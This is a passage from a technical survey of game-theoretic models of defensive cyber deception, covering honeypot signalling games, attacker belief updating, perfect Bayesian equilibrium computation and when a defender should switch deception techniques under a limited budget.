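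If the attacker can see the defender's efforts, the formula can break down. Suppose she always chooses the effort that suits her current mode, and he has become certain that she is using the banner. She then switches to decoy files and changes her effort to match. He gives that effort zero probability under the banner and gives every other mode zero probability, so applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. When an observation is impossible under the current belief, Huang and Zhu return to the initial belief. This lets the calculation continue, but an attacker who had just caught the defender changing her behaviour would hardly forget everything he had learned.

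The standard correction has two steps. Before looking at the new evidence, the attacker allows for the possibility that the mode has changed:

b̄(θ) = Σ_θ″ q(θ | θ″) b(θ″),

where q(θ | θ″) is the probability he gives to a change from θ″ to θ. Then he applies Bayes' rule with b̄ in place of b. If he thinks changes are impossible, the first step does nothing and the published update comes back.

For a single possible change from an old mode to a new one, with probability ρ at each stage, this is the recursion that Shiryaev introduced in the 1960s. If p is the belief that the change has happened and the new evidence is Λ times as likely after the change as before it,

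p̄ = p + (1 − p)ρ, and then p′ = p̄Λ / (p̄Λ + 1 − p̄).

Imagine that the attacker has made a couple of quick advances and gives a belief of only 0.02 to the strong technique in the earlier illustration. The defender now activates it, and he fails again and again, so the evidence favours the new mode by 3.5 to 1 at each stage:

| Failures since the switch | Belief if he rules out switches | Belief if he expects one with probability 0.2 per stage |
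|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The attacker's belief takes four stages to pass the 0.5 threshold if he doesn't expect a switch and two if he does, so expecting a switch alone halves the new belief window.

Expecting switches speeds up recognition most when the deception is subtle. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give the average delay of Shiryaev's method, when false alarms are rare, as roughly

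|ln α| / (D + |ln(1 − ρ)|),

where α is the probability of a false alarm and D the divergence. The expectation of a change adds directly to the learning speed. With ρ = 0.2 it adds 0.22 nats a stage, which takes the strong technique from 0.58 to 0.81 and the mild one from 0.10 to 0.33. The mild technique's great advantage was that it took five or six times as long to recognise, and against this attacker the ratio falls to about two and a half. The formula ranks techniques better than it forecasts delays. Even in a refined form, it predicted 10.3 observations in one of Veeravalli and Banerjee's tests where simulations gave 6.9, at a false-alarm rate of 12%. The gap was proportionally much smaller when false alarms were very rare.

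Expecting switches can also hurt the attacker by making him suspect deception when there is none. Suppose he starts with a belief of 0.02 that he is being deceived and expects a switch with probability 0.2 per stage. Three advances in a row leave his belief at 0.14, and one failure then raises it above 0.6, even though one attempt in five fails without any deception. An attacker who rules out switches would have a belief of 0.004 after the same four moves. A defender with a reputation for switching can therefore get some of the benefit without switching, provided that an attacker who wrongly suspects deception wastes effort on that suspicion.

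A constant ρ isn't quite right either, because the defender can switch only a limited number of times and can use each technique only once. If she starts without deception and has two switches, there are five possible situations: no deception yet, the banner only, the decoy files only, the banner followed by the decoys, or the decoys followed by the banner. An attacker who knew these rules would keep a probability for each situation and would know that no further switch could follow the last two. This requires only two more numbers than the published belief contains, so the extra computation is no reason to leave it out.

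Deciding how likely each switch is is harder, because the defender chooses when to switch. Ideally, q would come from her switching plan. If she plans to switch when the attacker reaches the developers' site, arriving there gives him reason to expect a new deception. Horák and colleagues' update can handle this because it lets the hidden state change during play and includes the informed player's strategy in the prediction. But her plan also depends on what he believes, so the upper layer would become a two-player game that the defender could no longer solve alone.

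An attacker who has no idea how often the defender switches could use CuSum, a cruder method described by Halme and Koivunen. It keeps a running score, adding the log-likelihood ratio of each observation but never letting the total fall below zero. In the illustration, a failure adds 1.25 and an advance subtracts 0.98. If he raises an alarm when the score reaches 2.5, two failures in a row are enough to trigger it, and false alarms will be at least 12 stages apart on average. Because the score can't fall below zero, earlier successes can't build up confidence that takes many failures to undo. CuSum also minimises the worst-case detection delay over all possible times of change, which is sensible when an opponent chooses the time.

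### Attackers who never suspect deception

In the illustration, an attacker who initially assigns deception a probability of 0.001 raises it above one half after six straight failures, but one who starts at exactly zero never updates. Correcting for switching changes this only if he thinks a deception might begin later, because the prediction step then gives deception some probability before each new piece of evidence.

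Yang and Zhu describe their attacker as unaware of the deception, but he assigns a probability to every mode, so he is uncertain rather than unaware. A strictly unaware attacker's picture of the game would not include the deception at all. Hypergames, which Bennett developed in the 1970s, model this situation. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, define a hypergame as a collection of perceptual games, one for each player, which can differ in who is playing, what they can do and what they want. Their example is rock-paper-scissors in which one player doesn't know that scissors exists. In that player's version paper can't lose, so it looks like the obvious choice, but an opponent who knows the full rules can beat it every time by playing scissors.

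In a first-level hypergame, each player acts on their own view of the game and nobody realises that these views differ. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player knows that they differ. Defensive deception against an unaware attacker belongs to the second level, since the defender knows both the real game and the game the attacker thinks he is playing. A hypergame Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in each relevant player's version of the game, so no player sees a reason to change strategy, even if their version is wrong.

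Kulkarni and Fu (2020), in *A Theory of Hypergames on Graphs for Synthesizing Dynamic Cyber Defense*, apply the idea to decoys. Their attacker takes decoy machines for real ones and doesn't know that he might be mistaken. The defender first solves the game as the attacker sees it, to find which of his moves would look sensible to him, and removes the rest. She then removes any of her own moves that would look irrational to him, because they might make him realise that his view of the game is wrong. Finally, she looks for a strategy that achieves her goal whichever of his remaining moves he chooses.

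In their case study, the attacker moves through a network of six hosts, one of them a decoy, and wants to compromise two of the others without touching the decoy. The defender can suspend certain services on one host. She can guarantee success from 131 states of the game if both players know where the decoy is, and from 193 if the attacker doesn't. Those 193 include the starting state, which the attacker believes is a winning state for him. This guarantee is stronger than any in the switching model because it doesn't depend on averages. But it assumes that the attacker never doubts his map and that every move has only one possible outcome, so he never has a run of odd failures to explain.

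Other hypergames let the attacker doubt. In Wan, Cho and colleagues' *Foureye*, an advanced persistent threat attacks through six stages, each side has eight strategies, and the attacker has some ability to detect deception. Each player acts on a perceived game and allows for being wrong about it by mixing two estimates:

(1 − g) × (expected payoff given current beliefs) + g × (expected payoff if the opponent does their worst).

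The weight g represents the player's uncertainty. If a strategy is worth 6 under current beliefs and 2 in the worst case, a player with g = 0.25 values it at 5. Greater uncertainty makes the attacker more cautious without making him suspect any particular mode, whereas in the Bayesian model doubt shifts probability to a specific mode.

A strictly unaware attacker gives every deception probability zero, so his belief in the active one never passes η, and the belief window lasts until he leaves. The entropy window never opens, because he is certain throughout. The defender should therefore activate whichever technique slows him most and leave it running. Switching would gain her nothing she couldn't have had from the start, and a visible change in the network might make him suspect deception.

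## Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and how it is computed

The attacker uses the defender's strategy to update his beliefs, and her best strategy depends on the beliefs he will form, so strategies and beliefs must be determined together. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE), each player's strategy is optimal given the beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. A game with one machine and one decision by each side is enough to show how PBE works and what it leaves undetermined.

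### A machine that may be a honeypot

*Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) analyses a signalling game, in which an informed player moves first and her move may reveal what she knows. The game is adapted from a 2011 model by Carroll and Grosu. Chance decides whether a machine is real or a honeypot. The defender knows which it is and chooses whether it looks like a normal machine or a honeypot. The attacker sees only how it looks, then attacks or withdraws. In Carroll and Grosu's model, the attacker could also give up some payoff to test the machine first.

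Suppose the attacker gains 4 by attacking a real machine, loses 6 by attacking a honeypot and gets nothing if he withdraws. If he gives probability q to a honeypot, attacking is worth 4(1 − q) − 6q = 4 − 10q, so he attacks only if q is below 0.4. The defender's payoffs here are Pawlick and Zhu's:

| | Attacker attacks | Attacker withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Real machine | −10 | 1 |
| Honeypot | 5 | 0 |

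In equilibrium, the defender can't always reveal which machines are real. If real machines looked normal and honeypots looked like honeypots, the attacker would attack only the real ones, and the defender would do better to swap their appearances.

Suppose half the machines are honeypots and the defender makes them all look normal. The attacker learns nothing from a machine's appearance, so his belief that it is a honeypot stays at 0.5 and he withdraws. The defender earns 0.5 on average. Whether this is an equilibrium depends on what the attacker would do if he met a machine that looked like a honeypot, which never happens while the defender keeps to her strategy. Bayes' rule can't determine his belief in that case because it would require dividing zero by zero. The definition of PBE for signalling games in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) allows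 him any belief in such cases.

If the attacker would believe that an odd-looking machine is a honeypot with probability above 0.4, he withdraws from it too, and the defender gains nothing by changing any machine's look. If his probability would be below 0.4, he attacks, and the defender does better by letting her honeypots look like honeypots and collecting 5 for each. At exactly 0.4 he is indifferent, so withdrawing is still optimal. Making every machine look normal is therefore an equilibrium only if the attacker would assign a probability of at least 0.4 to a honeypot on seeing the look the defender never uses.

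An attacker who asks why a machine looks odd should suspect a honeypot, because the defender can gain by provoking an attack on a honeypot but not on a real machine. PBE doesn't require the attacker to reason this way, so an analyst who wants him to must add that assumption.

The result is also sensitive to the share of honeypots. With 41% honeypots, the attacker withdraws from everything and the defender's average payoff is 0.59, but with 39% he attacks everything and her average falls to −4.15. Pawlick and Zhu warn that this makes a defender near the threshold vulnerable to a malicious attacker. At 41%, an attacker willing to accept an average loss of 0.1 could reduce her payoff by about 4.4 per machine.

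### Deception that leaks evidence

Real attackers test for honeypots, for example by timing certain processor instructions that run more slowly on the virtual machines that often host honeypots. Pawlick and Zhu model such tests as an alarm that may go off after the defender chooses the look. In one case, the alarm goes off with probability 0.8 if the look is false and 0.5 if it is true.

Suppose half of the machines are honeypots and every machine looks normal. If there is no alarm, the attacker's probability that a machine is a honeypot falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29, and he attacks. After an alarm, it rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 0.62, and he withdraws. He therefore attacks half of the real machines but only a fifth of the honeypots, and both rates are bad for the defender.

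No belief the attacker could hold about the unused look now makes this arrangement an equilibrium. To keep the defender from switching any machine's look, he would have to attack at least half of the real machines she switched but at most a fifth of the honeypots she switched. A honeypot that looks like one sets off the alarm half the time, so the limit on honeypots means that his probabilities of attacking with and without an alarm can add up to at most 0.4. He would then attack at most 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%, of the real machines that looked like honeypots, which is less than the required half.

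Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, prove that this happens whenever the share of honeypots is in a middle range, which for these numbers runs from about 29% to 52%. There the players have to randomise. At 50%, the defender makes 90% of real machines and 96% of honeypots look like honeypots. Without an alarm, the attacker attacks machines that look normal and leaves the others. After an alarm he attacks 23% of those that look normal and 77% of those that look like honeypots. (The preprint appears to swap its formulas for the defender's probabilities between two cases. These figures come from working out directly what makes each player indifferent.)

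In this equilibrium, the attacker attacks 62% of the real machines and 38% of the honeypots. The defender's average payoff drops from 0.5 to −1.9, while the attacker's rises only from 0 to 0.08. To deter him completely, she now needs honeypots to make up about 52% of her machines, up from 40%.

The leak can also help the defender. With 35% honeypots and no alarm, the attacker attacks every machine, and the defender's average payoff is −4.75. The alarm raises her average to −3.08 because he leaves some real machines alone, and it raises his from 0.5 to 0.79. Pawlick and Zhu found the same effect with their own payoffs when honeypots made up roughly 30% to 40% of the network. Both players can gain because their interests aren't exactly opposed. In the switching model, the defender gains whatever the attacker loses at each stage, so better evidence for him can never help her.

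When players' interests are not opposed, information can even hurt the player who receives it. In an exercise from Huang and Zhu's 2018 chapter, two players choose without knowing which of two payoff tables applies, and each averages 18.5. If the first player learns the table and the second knows this, the second changes his action to protect himself, and the first then averages only 12.

### The definition for a game with many stages

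An intrusion involves a series of such inferences. Suppose one mode stays active throughout, as the lower layer of the switching model assumes. The defender's strategy π_d gives the probability that she chooses each effort, for every stage, position and mode. The attacker's strategy π_a does the same for every stage and position. A PBE must satisfy two conditions, adapted here from Huang and Zhu's 2019 paper.

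The first is belief consistency: the attacker's belief b^k at each stage must follow from his belief at the previous stage by Bayes' rule, with the equilibrium strategies plugged in. The second is sequential rationality. From every stage k and position s onward, neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy:

U_d(π_d*, π_a*; s, θ) + ε ≥ U_d(π_d, π_a*; s, θ) for every mode θ and every alternative π_d,

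U_a(π_d*, π_a*; s, b^k) + ε ≥ U_a(π_d*, π_a; s, b^k) for every alternative π_a.

U_d and U_a are the expected totals from stage k to the end. The defender calculates hers for the mode she knows, and the attacker averages his over the modes. If ε is zero, the strategies and beliefs form a PBE; otherwise, they form an ε-PBE. The second condition covers positions that the players never reach in equilibrium, so the strategies specify what to do if the players reach one by accident.

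Huang and Zhu's game has private information on both sides, because the defender doesn't know whether the user is an attacker or legitimate. In the switching model, only the defender's mode is hidden. This simplifies the attacker's half of the problem but not the defender's. The solution must still include what she would do in modes she isn't using, because the attacker learns about the mode by comparing what she would do in each.

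Any pair of strategies is an ε-PBE if ε is large enough, so the size of ε matters. In the software company's example, where successful deception can earn up to 200 points over 20 stages, an ε of 1 is strict, while an ε of 50 excludes very few pairs of strategies.

### Weaker and stronger kinds of equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium requires only that neither player can gain by changing their whole plan, so a plan can include threats that the player would not carry out. For example, the attacker might also have the option to wipe a machine, which would lower his own payoff by 3 whatever the machine is. If he plans to wipe every machine that looks like a honeypot, the defender may avoid making machines look that way, and the attacker then loses nothing by the plan because he never has to carry it out. Bayesian Nash equilibrium adds private information by having each player average over the other's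 possible types, but it still allows this threat. PBE rules it out because withdrawing is better for the attacker than wiping, whatever he believes about the machine.

Sequential equilibrium, which Kreps and Wilson introduced in 1982, also limits what players may believe after an unexpected action. If players occasionally slip, so that every action has a positive probability, Bayes' rule gives a belief after every action. A belief is allowed only if it is the limit of such beliefs as the probability of slips approaches zero. This excludes no beliefs about the unused look in the honeypot game, because the defender might slip with real machines and honeypots in any ratio.

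In 1991, Fudenberg and Tirole compared perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) with sequential equilibrium for games in which players see each other's moves. They defined a stricter version of PBE, in which a player's action can't signal anything that the player doesn't know. This version coincides with sequential equilibrium if each player has at most two types or the game has only two periods. The software company's game has three modes and at least five stages, so it meets neither condition.

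How much this matters for the switching model depends on what the attacker sees. If he observes only his own progress, very little can surprise him, because he either advances or gets stuck, and under the published probabilities both can happen in every mode, unless the missing probability is zero in one of them. If he also sees the defender's efforts, any effort that her equilibrium strategy never uses would surprise him, and the analyst would have to decide what the attacker infers from it.

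### When an equilibrium exists

A PBE always exists if the game has finitely many types, actions, positions and stages, and the players remember everything they have seen and done. Kreps and Wilson proved that every such game has a sequential equilibrium, and every sequential equilibrium is a PBE. Without these conditions, an equilibrium may not exist. *An LP Approach for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Repeated Bayesian Games* (2017) notes that the games in its title have a Nash equilibrium if they are finitely long or discounted, but may have none if they go on forever and players care about their average payoff.

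Position-based strategies violate perfect recall because the attacker can't take his own earlier efforts into account. A game without perfect recall may have no equilibrium.

For example, suppose an intruder must use one of two tools at each of two stages. If he uses different tools, he loses 5. If he uses the same tool twice, he gains 1 when the defender has prepared for the other tool and loses 1 when she has prepared for his. The game is zero-sum. If he can remember which tool he used first, there is an equilibrium in which he chooses a tool by coin toss and uses it at both stages, while she guesses at random. If he can't remember, he can only randomise separately at each stage, which risks mixing the tools and is always worse than committing to one of them. But if he commits to a tool, she prepares for it, and he would do better with the other, so there is no equilibrium.

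The switching model does not penalise mixed tools, but memory matters there too, because what the attacker learned from a failure depends on what he tried. An attacker who departs from his planned effort should also interpret the result differently, but a belief attached to his position assumes that he followed the plan. Huang and Zhu use ε-PBE instead when an exact equilibrium may not exist.

### Working forwards and backwards

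To compute a PBE, one has to run two calculations that depend on each other and go in opposite directions. Beliefs go forwards from the initial belief and need the strategies. Strategies go backwards from the last stage, because the value of an effort depends on what happens later, and they need the beliefs. Huang and Zhu's 2019 algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Guess the players' beliefs at every stage and position.
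2. Treat these beliefs as fixed. Starting at the last stage and working back, find an equilibrium of the one-stage game at each position, counting both the immediate payoffs and the values already calculated for the next stage.
3. Starting from the initial belief, update the beliefs forwards using the new strategies.
4. If the strategies still satisfy sequential rationality to within ε under the new beliefs, stop. Otherwise return to step 2 with the new beliefs.

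With five positions and stages numbered 0 to 10, each round solves 55 small games. To find an equilibrium of each one, Huang and Zhu set up a constrained optimisation problem. In the one-sided case, let Q_d^θ be the defender's immediate payoff in mode θ plus the value of what follows, and let Q_a^θ be the same for the attacker. The program chooses both players' strategies and a set of numbers v_d(θ) and v_a to maximise

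Σ_θ w(θ) [E(Q_d^θ) − v_d(θ)] + [Σ_θ b(θ) E(Q_a^θ) − v_a],

where E is the average over both players' random choices and the weights w(θ) can be any positive numbers. The constraints require v_d(θ) to be at least as large as what the defender could expect from any single effort in mode θ. They require v_a to be at least as large as what the attacker could expect from any of his.

The maximum is always zero. A player who randomises gets an average of the payoffs from the different efforts, and an average can't exceed the best of them, so each bracket is zero or negative. A bracket is zero only if that player uses only best efforts, so all the brackets are zero exactly when the strategies form an equilibrium. Because a finite one-stage game always has an equilibrium, zero is attainable.

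Suppose the attacker from the earlier example, who assigns probability 0.2 to no deception, 0.5 to the banner and 0.3 to the decoy files, is at the last stage. In equilibrium he prepares for the banner, his expected payoff is −7.5, and every bracket is zero. If a solver proposed that he prepare for the decoy files, his expected payoff would be −8.5, while v_a could be no lower than −7.5. The total would be −1 because this choice lowers his expected payoff by 1.

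This makes a failure easy to recognise, which is useful because the program is hard to solve. The program multiplies one player's probabilities by the other's, so an ordinary solver can get stuck at a local optimum. Huang and Zhu use BARON, a solver designed to find the global optimum.

### Where the algorithm can fail

The zero test verifies the solution of each one-stage game for the beliefs supplied, but not that those beliefs will stay the same after the next update. Huang and Zhu don't prove that the rounds converge. Their printed algorithm limits the number of rounds and labels its output an ε-PBE even if it stopped only because it reached the limit. They report quick convergence in their case study of a chemical plant, but anyone who applies the method elsewhere should check sequential rationality again at the end.

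The honeypot game without alarms shows how the rounds can fail to converge. Suppose the initial guess is that a normal-looking machine is a honeypot with probability 0.2 and an odd-looking one with probability 0.8. The attacker then attacks only normal-looking machines, so the defender makes her honeypots look normal and her real machines look odd. After the update, the attacker is certain that odd-looking machines are real and attacks only those. The defender then reverses the looks, the attacker's beliefs reverse too, and the cycle repeats forever.

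Yet when half the machines are honeypots, this game has an equilibrium in which every machine looks normal. If the initial guess had been 0.5 for both looks, the attacker would have withdrawn from every machine, and the defender would have had no reason to change any machine's look. So Huang and Zhu's 2018 chapter is wrong to say that no PBE exists if the iteration fails to converge. Trying several initial guesses can help, as can averaging each new belief with earlier ones so that it changes less abruptly, but neither method guarantees convergence.

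Huang and Zhu's rule of returning to the prior after an impossible event also influences which equilibrium the algorithm finds. In the honeypot game, it favours equilibria in which all machines look the same, because the attacker treats an unused look just as he treats the usual one and the defender can't gain by using it. This outcome may be sensible, but a different rule could give a different equilibrium.

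Attaching beliefs to positions causes a further problem. An attacker at human resources at stage 5 may have been there at stage 4 or may have just arrived from IT. The update starts from the belief at one earlier position, so the two routes can give different beliefs for the same position and stage. When they differ, the programmer has to choose one or average them, weighted by how likely each route was.

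Even when the algorithm works, it finds only one equilibrium, and there may be others. Suppose the attacker assigns probability 0.4 to no deception, 0.4 to the banner and 0.2 to the decoy files. He has an expected loss of 8 whether he prepares for no deception or for the banner, so either choice can be part of an equilibrium. If the banner is active, the defender's payoff is 10 in one equilibrium and 5 in the other.

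Because the stage payoffs are zero-sum, the average over the modes is 8 in both cases. But the upper layer uses the banner's value when the banner is active, not this average, and that value depends on how the solver breaks a tie. Equilibria can also differ in how quickly the attacker learns, which would change the belief window. A careful analyst would compute several equilibria and check whether the switching plan stays the same.

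### Solving for everything at once

*Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) avoids the alternation by using a single program that contains both players' strategies after every possible history and the beliefs that follow from them. In this game, only the attacker knows his type, and the defender learns about it by watching which targets he attacks. He may attack a less attractive target early on to mislead her.

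The program minimises a number δ. For each action the attacker might take, δ must be at least as large as the probability of the action times the difference between its payoff and that of his best action. Similar conditions apply to the defender. If both players use only their best actions, every product is zero, so here too an optimum of zero identifies an equilibrium. The method has no rounds that could cycle, but the solver still has to find the optimum of a nonlinear program.

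The program grows quickly with the length of the game. Nguyen and colleagues prove that there is always an equilibrium in which strategies depend only on the attacker's past actions, so their program can leave out the defender's. Even so, with five targets it must cover 31 histories in a three-step game and about 2.4 million in a ten-step game. Their three-step games with five targets took more than 24 minutes to solve.

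Their definition of PBE also tests only histories that occur in play. After an attack that no type would make, every type has weight zero in the defender's part of the program, so almost any response passes this test. To fix this, they replace the players' behaviour after such an attack with an equilibrium of the remaining game, and argue that the result is a sequential equilibrium. Their proof doesn't separately check that the earlier moves are still optimal, and they might not be if a player had avoided the attack only because of the old response.

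When the defender publicly commits to her odds before each attack, she can choose among infinitely many odds, so Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether a PBE exists. They suggest restricting her to a finite list of odds and computing an ε-PBE.

*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* assumes that once the attacker has seen the defender's action, he learns nothing more about her type from his own last action or the position he reached. This makes the problem easier by allowing the use of linear programming, for which fast and reliable solvers exist. The assumption doesn't hold in the switching model, where the attacker learns mainly from whether he advances.

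### Strategies that depend on belief

Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos removed the circularity in a different way, by making strategies depend on the belief itself. The attacker's rule specifies an action for each combination of stage, position and belief, so two attackers who reach human resources at stage 5 with different suspicions can act differently. They call the resulting equilibrium a structured PBE. *An LP Approach for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Repeated Bayesian Games* groups it with a related concept based on the information that all players share, and notes that recursive formulas exist for both.

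The backward calculation covers every belief the attacker might hold, not just a guessed one. At each belief, it searches for strategies that are optimal when the next belief follows from those same strategies. A single forward pass then computes the beliefs that actually arise, so neither pass has to be repeated. If something happens that had zero probability under these strategies, a rule is still needed to choose the new belief, but the players already have a strategy for whatever belief the rule selects.

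This requires much more computation. With three modes and beliefs in steps of 0.05, there are 231 possible beliefs, so the software company's game would require solving 12,705 small problems instead of the 55 in each of Huang and Zhu's rounds. Each problem is also harder, because a slight change in the defender's strategy changes what the attacker will believe next. In general, the problems are not all guaranteed to have solutions.

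The method also requires that both players can work out the attacker's belief. They can if each sees the other's action one stage late, as Huang and Zhu assume. If the attacker's efforts are hidden from the defender, she can't work out his belief, because she can't tell how much he has learned from a failure without knowing what he tried.

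## When to switch under a limited budget

In the upper layer, Yang and Zhu take the lower-layer strategies and beliefs as given and ask at each stage whether the defender should keep her current deception or replace it. A switch used now can't be used later, so she has to compare what it would gain her now with what it might gain her at every later stage.

### The stay-or-switch recursion

The calculation starts at the end of the intrusion and works backwards. Let V^k(s, b, θ, m, Θ̄) be the most the defender can expect from stage k onward, where Θ̄ is the set of techniques she has already used, including the current one. At the last stage she has no decision left and receives the final payoff for the attacker's position:

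V^K = U_T(s).

At an earlier stage, running mode j is worth

W(j, m′, Θ̄′) = E[ U^j(s, b, a_d, a_a) + V^{k+1}(s′, b′, j, m′, Θ̄′) ].

U^j is the stage payoff, which counts only while the attacker's belief in mode j is at or below the threshold η. The average E runs over both players' efforts, which follow the lower-layer strategies, and over the attacker's next position s′, which depends on mode j. The defender then compares two numbers:

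stay = W(θ, m, Θ̄),

switch = the largest W(j, m − 1, Θ̄ ∪ {j}) over all unused techniques j.

V^k is the larger of the two, or the value of staying if she has no switches or no unused techniques left. The switching plan records the better option in each situation.

At the software company's last decision before the horizon, the banner is active, the attacker assigns probability 0.7 to the banner and 0.2 to the decoy files, and η is 0.5. He prepares for the banner, and the defender matches whichever mode she picks. If she stays, he advances with probability 0.2, and her stage payoff is zero because he has recognised the banner. If she switches to decoy files, she earns 10, and he advances with a probability that is missing from the published table but should lie between 0 and 0.1.

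| Attacker's position | Value of staying | Value of switching | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | 90 | 105 to 110 | 15 to 20 |
| IT | 42 | 56 to 60 | 14 to 18 |
| Human resources | 8 | 19 to 20 | 11 to 12 |
| Developers' site | −20 | 0 to 10 | 20 to 30 |

Since this is her last chance to switch, the defender should do so wherever the attacker is. The gain from switching is smallest when he is at human resources, because an advance from there lowers her final payoff by only 10, compared with 50 from the web server and 100 from the developers' site. The gain therefore doesn't rise steadily as he gets closer to the asset. With these payoffs, a defender who had to ration her switches might use one when he is at the web server but save it when he is at human resources.

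In *When to Deceive*, Yang and Zhu write the problem both as a recursion and as a choice of switching times and techniques. The second formula appears to leave out the stages after the last switch, and it has no final payoff. The recursion includes both, so it is the version to reproduce.

### The size of the plan

With three modes and a budget of two, a defender who starts without deception can be in five situations, depending on which techniques she has used and in what order. Each situation determines the current mode, the used set and the number of switches left. The belief doesn't increase the count, because planning assigns a single belief to each stage and position. Five situations, five positions and ten decision stages give 250 entries, but only 192 can occur because the attacker needs time to advance and the defender needs time to switch. The total is 125 entries for a horizon of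 5 and 500 for a horizon of 20.

The published algorithm loops over every combination of position, mode, switches left and set of techniques already used. There are 360 combinations per stage, or 3,600 in all. Most are impossible, such as those where the defender's current technique is not in the set of techniques already used.

The used set is what makes larger problems grow. With n deception techniques, a defender who has switched j times can have used any j of them, and any of those can be the current one. The number of situations is therefore

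1 + Σ j × C(n, j), summed over j from 1 to M,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j techniques from n. Ten techniques and three switches give 461 situations, and ten switches give 5,121. If the defender could reuse techniques, she would need to track only the current mode and the number of switches left.

During an intrusion, the attacker updates his belief using the efforts that the players actually chose, so he will usually hold a belief for which the plan has no entry. Recomputing the plan during the attack would be easy in Yang and Zhu's own example, although they consider it impractical. Each entry compares at most three options, and each option averages over nine pairs of efforts and two possible next positions, so the whole table needs at most 13,500 small products. The equilibrium that the plan relies on takes longer to compute, but their execution scheme already recalculates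 it a few stages ahead.

### A larger budget against a fixed attacker

If the attacker's strategy and beliefs stay fixed, a larger budget can never lower the defender's value, because she can follow the plan she would have used with the smaller budget and leave the extra switch unused. The same result follows from the recursion by backward induction. At stage K, the value doesn't depend on m. If an extra switch doesn't lower the value at stage k + 1, it can't lower the value of either staying or switching at stage k, so it can't lower the larger of the two.

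A switch takes effect in the stage when the defender makes it, so a defender who starts without deception and has one switch can also act as if she had started with the banner or the decoy files. Her value is therefore at least as high as that of the best single mode. In Yang and Zhu's simulations, the defender's value rises with the budget, but the method guarantees that it won't fall, so only the size of the gain is informative.

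### Three stages and one switch

A smaller example shows when timing matters. An attacker has three stages in which to make two advances, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8. He reaches the asset with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

The defender has one switch, and her only goal is to keep the attacker from the asset. Suppose first that her deception cuts his chance of advancing to 0.3 for a single stage and then stops working. He succeeds if he advances in both of the other stages (0.64), or in exactly one of them (0.32) and also in the disrupted stage (0.3). His chance of success is therefore 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.3 = 0.736, whichever stage she picks. Watching his progress first doesn't help her either, because only the number of advances counts.

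Timing begins to matter if the effect fades over two stages, with his chance at 0.3 in the first and 0.5 in the second:

| Switch at | His chances in the three stages | He reaches the asset |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Stage 2 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Stage 3 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.736 |

A defender who waits until stage 3 loses the second half of the effect. She can afford to wait one stage, but no longer.

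The attacker's position can instead favor waiting. Suppose the deception lasts one stage and works only when he is next to the asset, as a forged credential for the last server might. Activating it at once wastes it, and he succeeds with probability 0.896. Waiting until he is one advance away lowers that probability to 0.736. If a technique both fades and depends on position, the defender has to weigh the two effects, which the recursion does automatically.

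The same example shows that extra switches don't always bring diminishing returns. With techniques that each cut the attacker's chance of success at one stage to 0.3, his overall chance of success is 0.896 with no switches, 0.736 with one, 0.426 with two and 0.216 with three. The second switch is worth nearly twice as much as the first, because he can fail at one stage and still succeed overall, but not at two. Yang and Zhu suggest using the value at the first stage to decide whether to raise the budget. A manager who tried one extra switch, saw a modest gain and stopped could miss the larger gain from the next one.

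### The combined solution

Yang and Zhu call the combined solution of the two layers a cyber warfare equilibrium. It requires the lower-layer strategies and beliefs to form an ε-PBE for a mode that stays fixed until the end, and the switching plan to maximise the defender's value given those strategies and beliefs. The attacker therefore never adjusts his strategy to the switching plan, though he might gain a good deal by doing so.

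If the attacker in the one-stage version of the example can also work carefully, he advances with probability 0.6 whether or not the deception is active. Ordinary work still succeeds with probability 0.8 without the deception and 0.3 with it. Against an attacker who always works in the ordinary way, switching at any of the three stages leaves him with a 0.736 chance of overall success. The published algorithm doesn't switch when the two options tie, so it would wait until stage 3. An attacker who knows the algorithm will therefore work carefully at stage 3, and his overall chance of success is 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.832. The switch lowers that chance by 0.064, compared with the 0.16 expected if he always worked in the ordinary way.

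The defender can recover the full 0.16 by choosing the switching stage at random, with equal probabilities. The attacker then does best to work in the ordinary way throughout, even if he reconsiders after every success and failure, and his chance returns to 0.736. Every switching time is equally good against ordinary work, so she has no reason to change either, and this pair of strategies is an equilibrium. The recursion can't find this equilibrium because it considers only plans without randomness. One of these is always optimal against a fixed opponent, but the recursion doesn't account for the harm in being predictable.

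This problem remains even though *When to Deceive* calls its model a Stackelberg game, because the attacker's strategy is a response to a defender who never switches.

In a PBE of the whole game, switching would be part of the defender's strategy, and the attacker would have beliefs about how many switches she has left. His strategy would have to be optimal given the switches still to come, and hers would have to be optimal given his replies. Both players would also have to account for the final payoff, which currently enters only the upper layer.

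The belief threshold is a further obstacle because it makes the defender's payoff depend directly on what the attacker thinks, as well as on what the players do. Game theorists call these psychological games, and the usual existence results for equilibria don't cover them. The payoff also jumps at the threshold η, which makes it harder to prove that an equilibrium exists, because a tiny change in belief can change the defender's best choice.

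If the whole game were zero-sum, a larger budget could never hurt the defender. Her equilibrium value would be the most she could secure against any reply, and an extra option can't reduce that. But the switching model isn't zero-sum as a whole, because the threshold and the final payoff affect only the defender. An attacker who knows that the defender can switch may be harder to fool from the start, so a larger budget might leave the defender worse off.

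### Waiting out a switch, or provoking one

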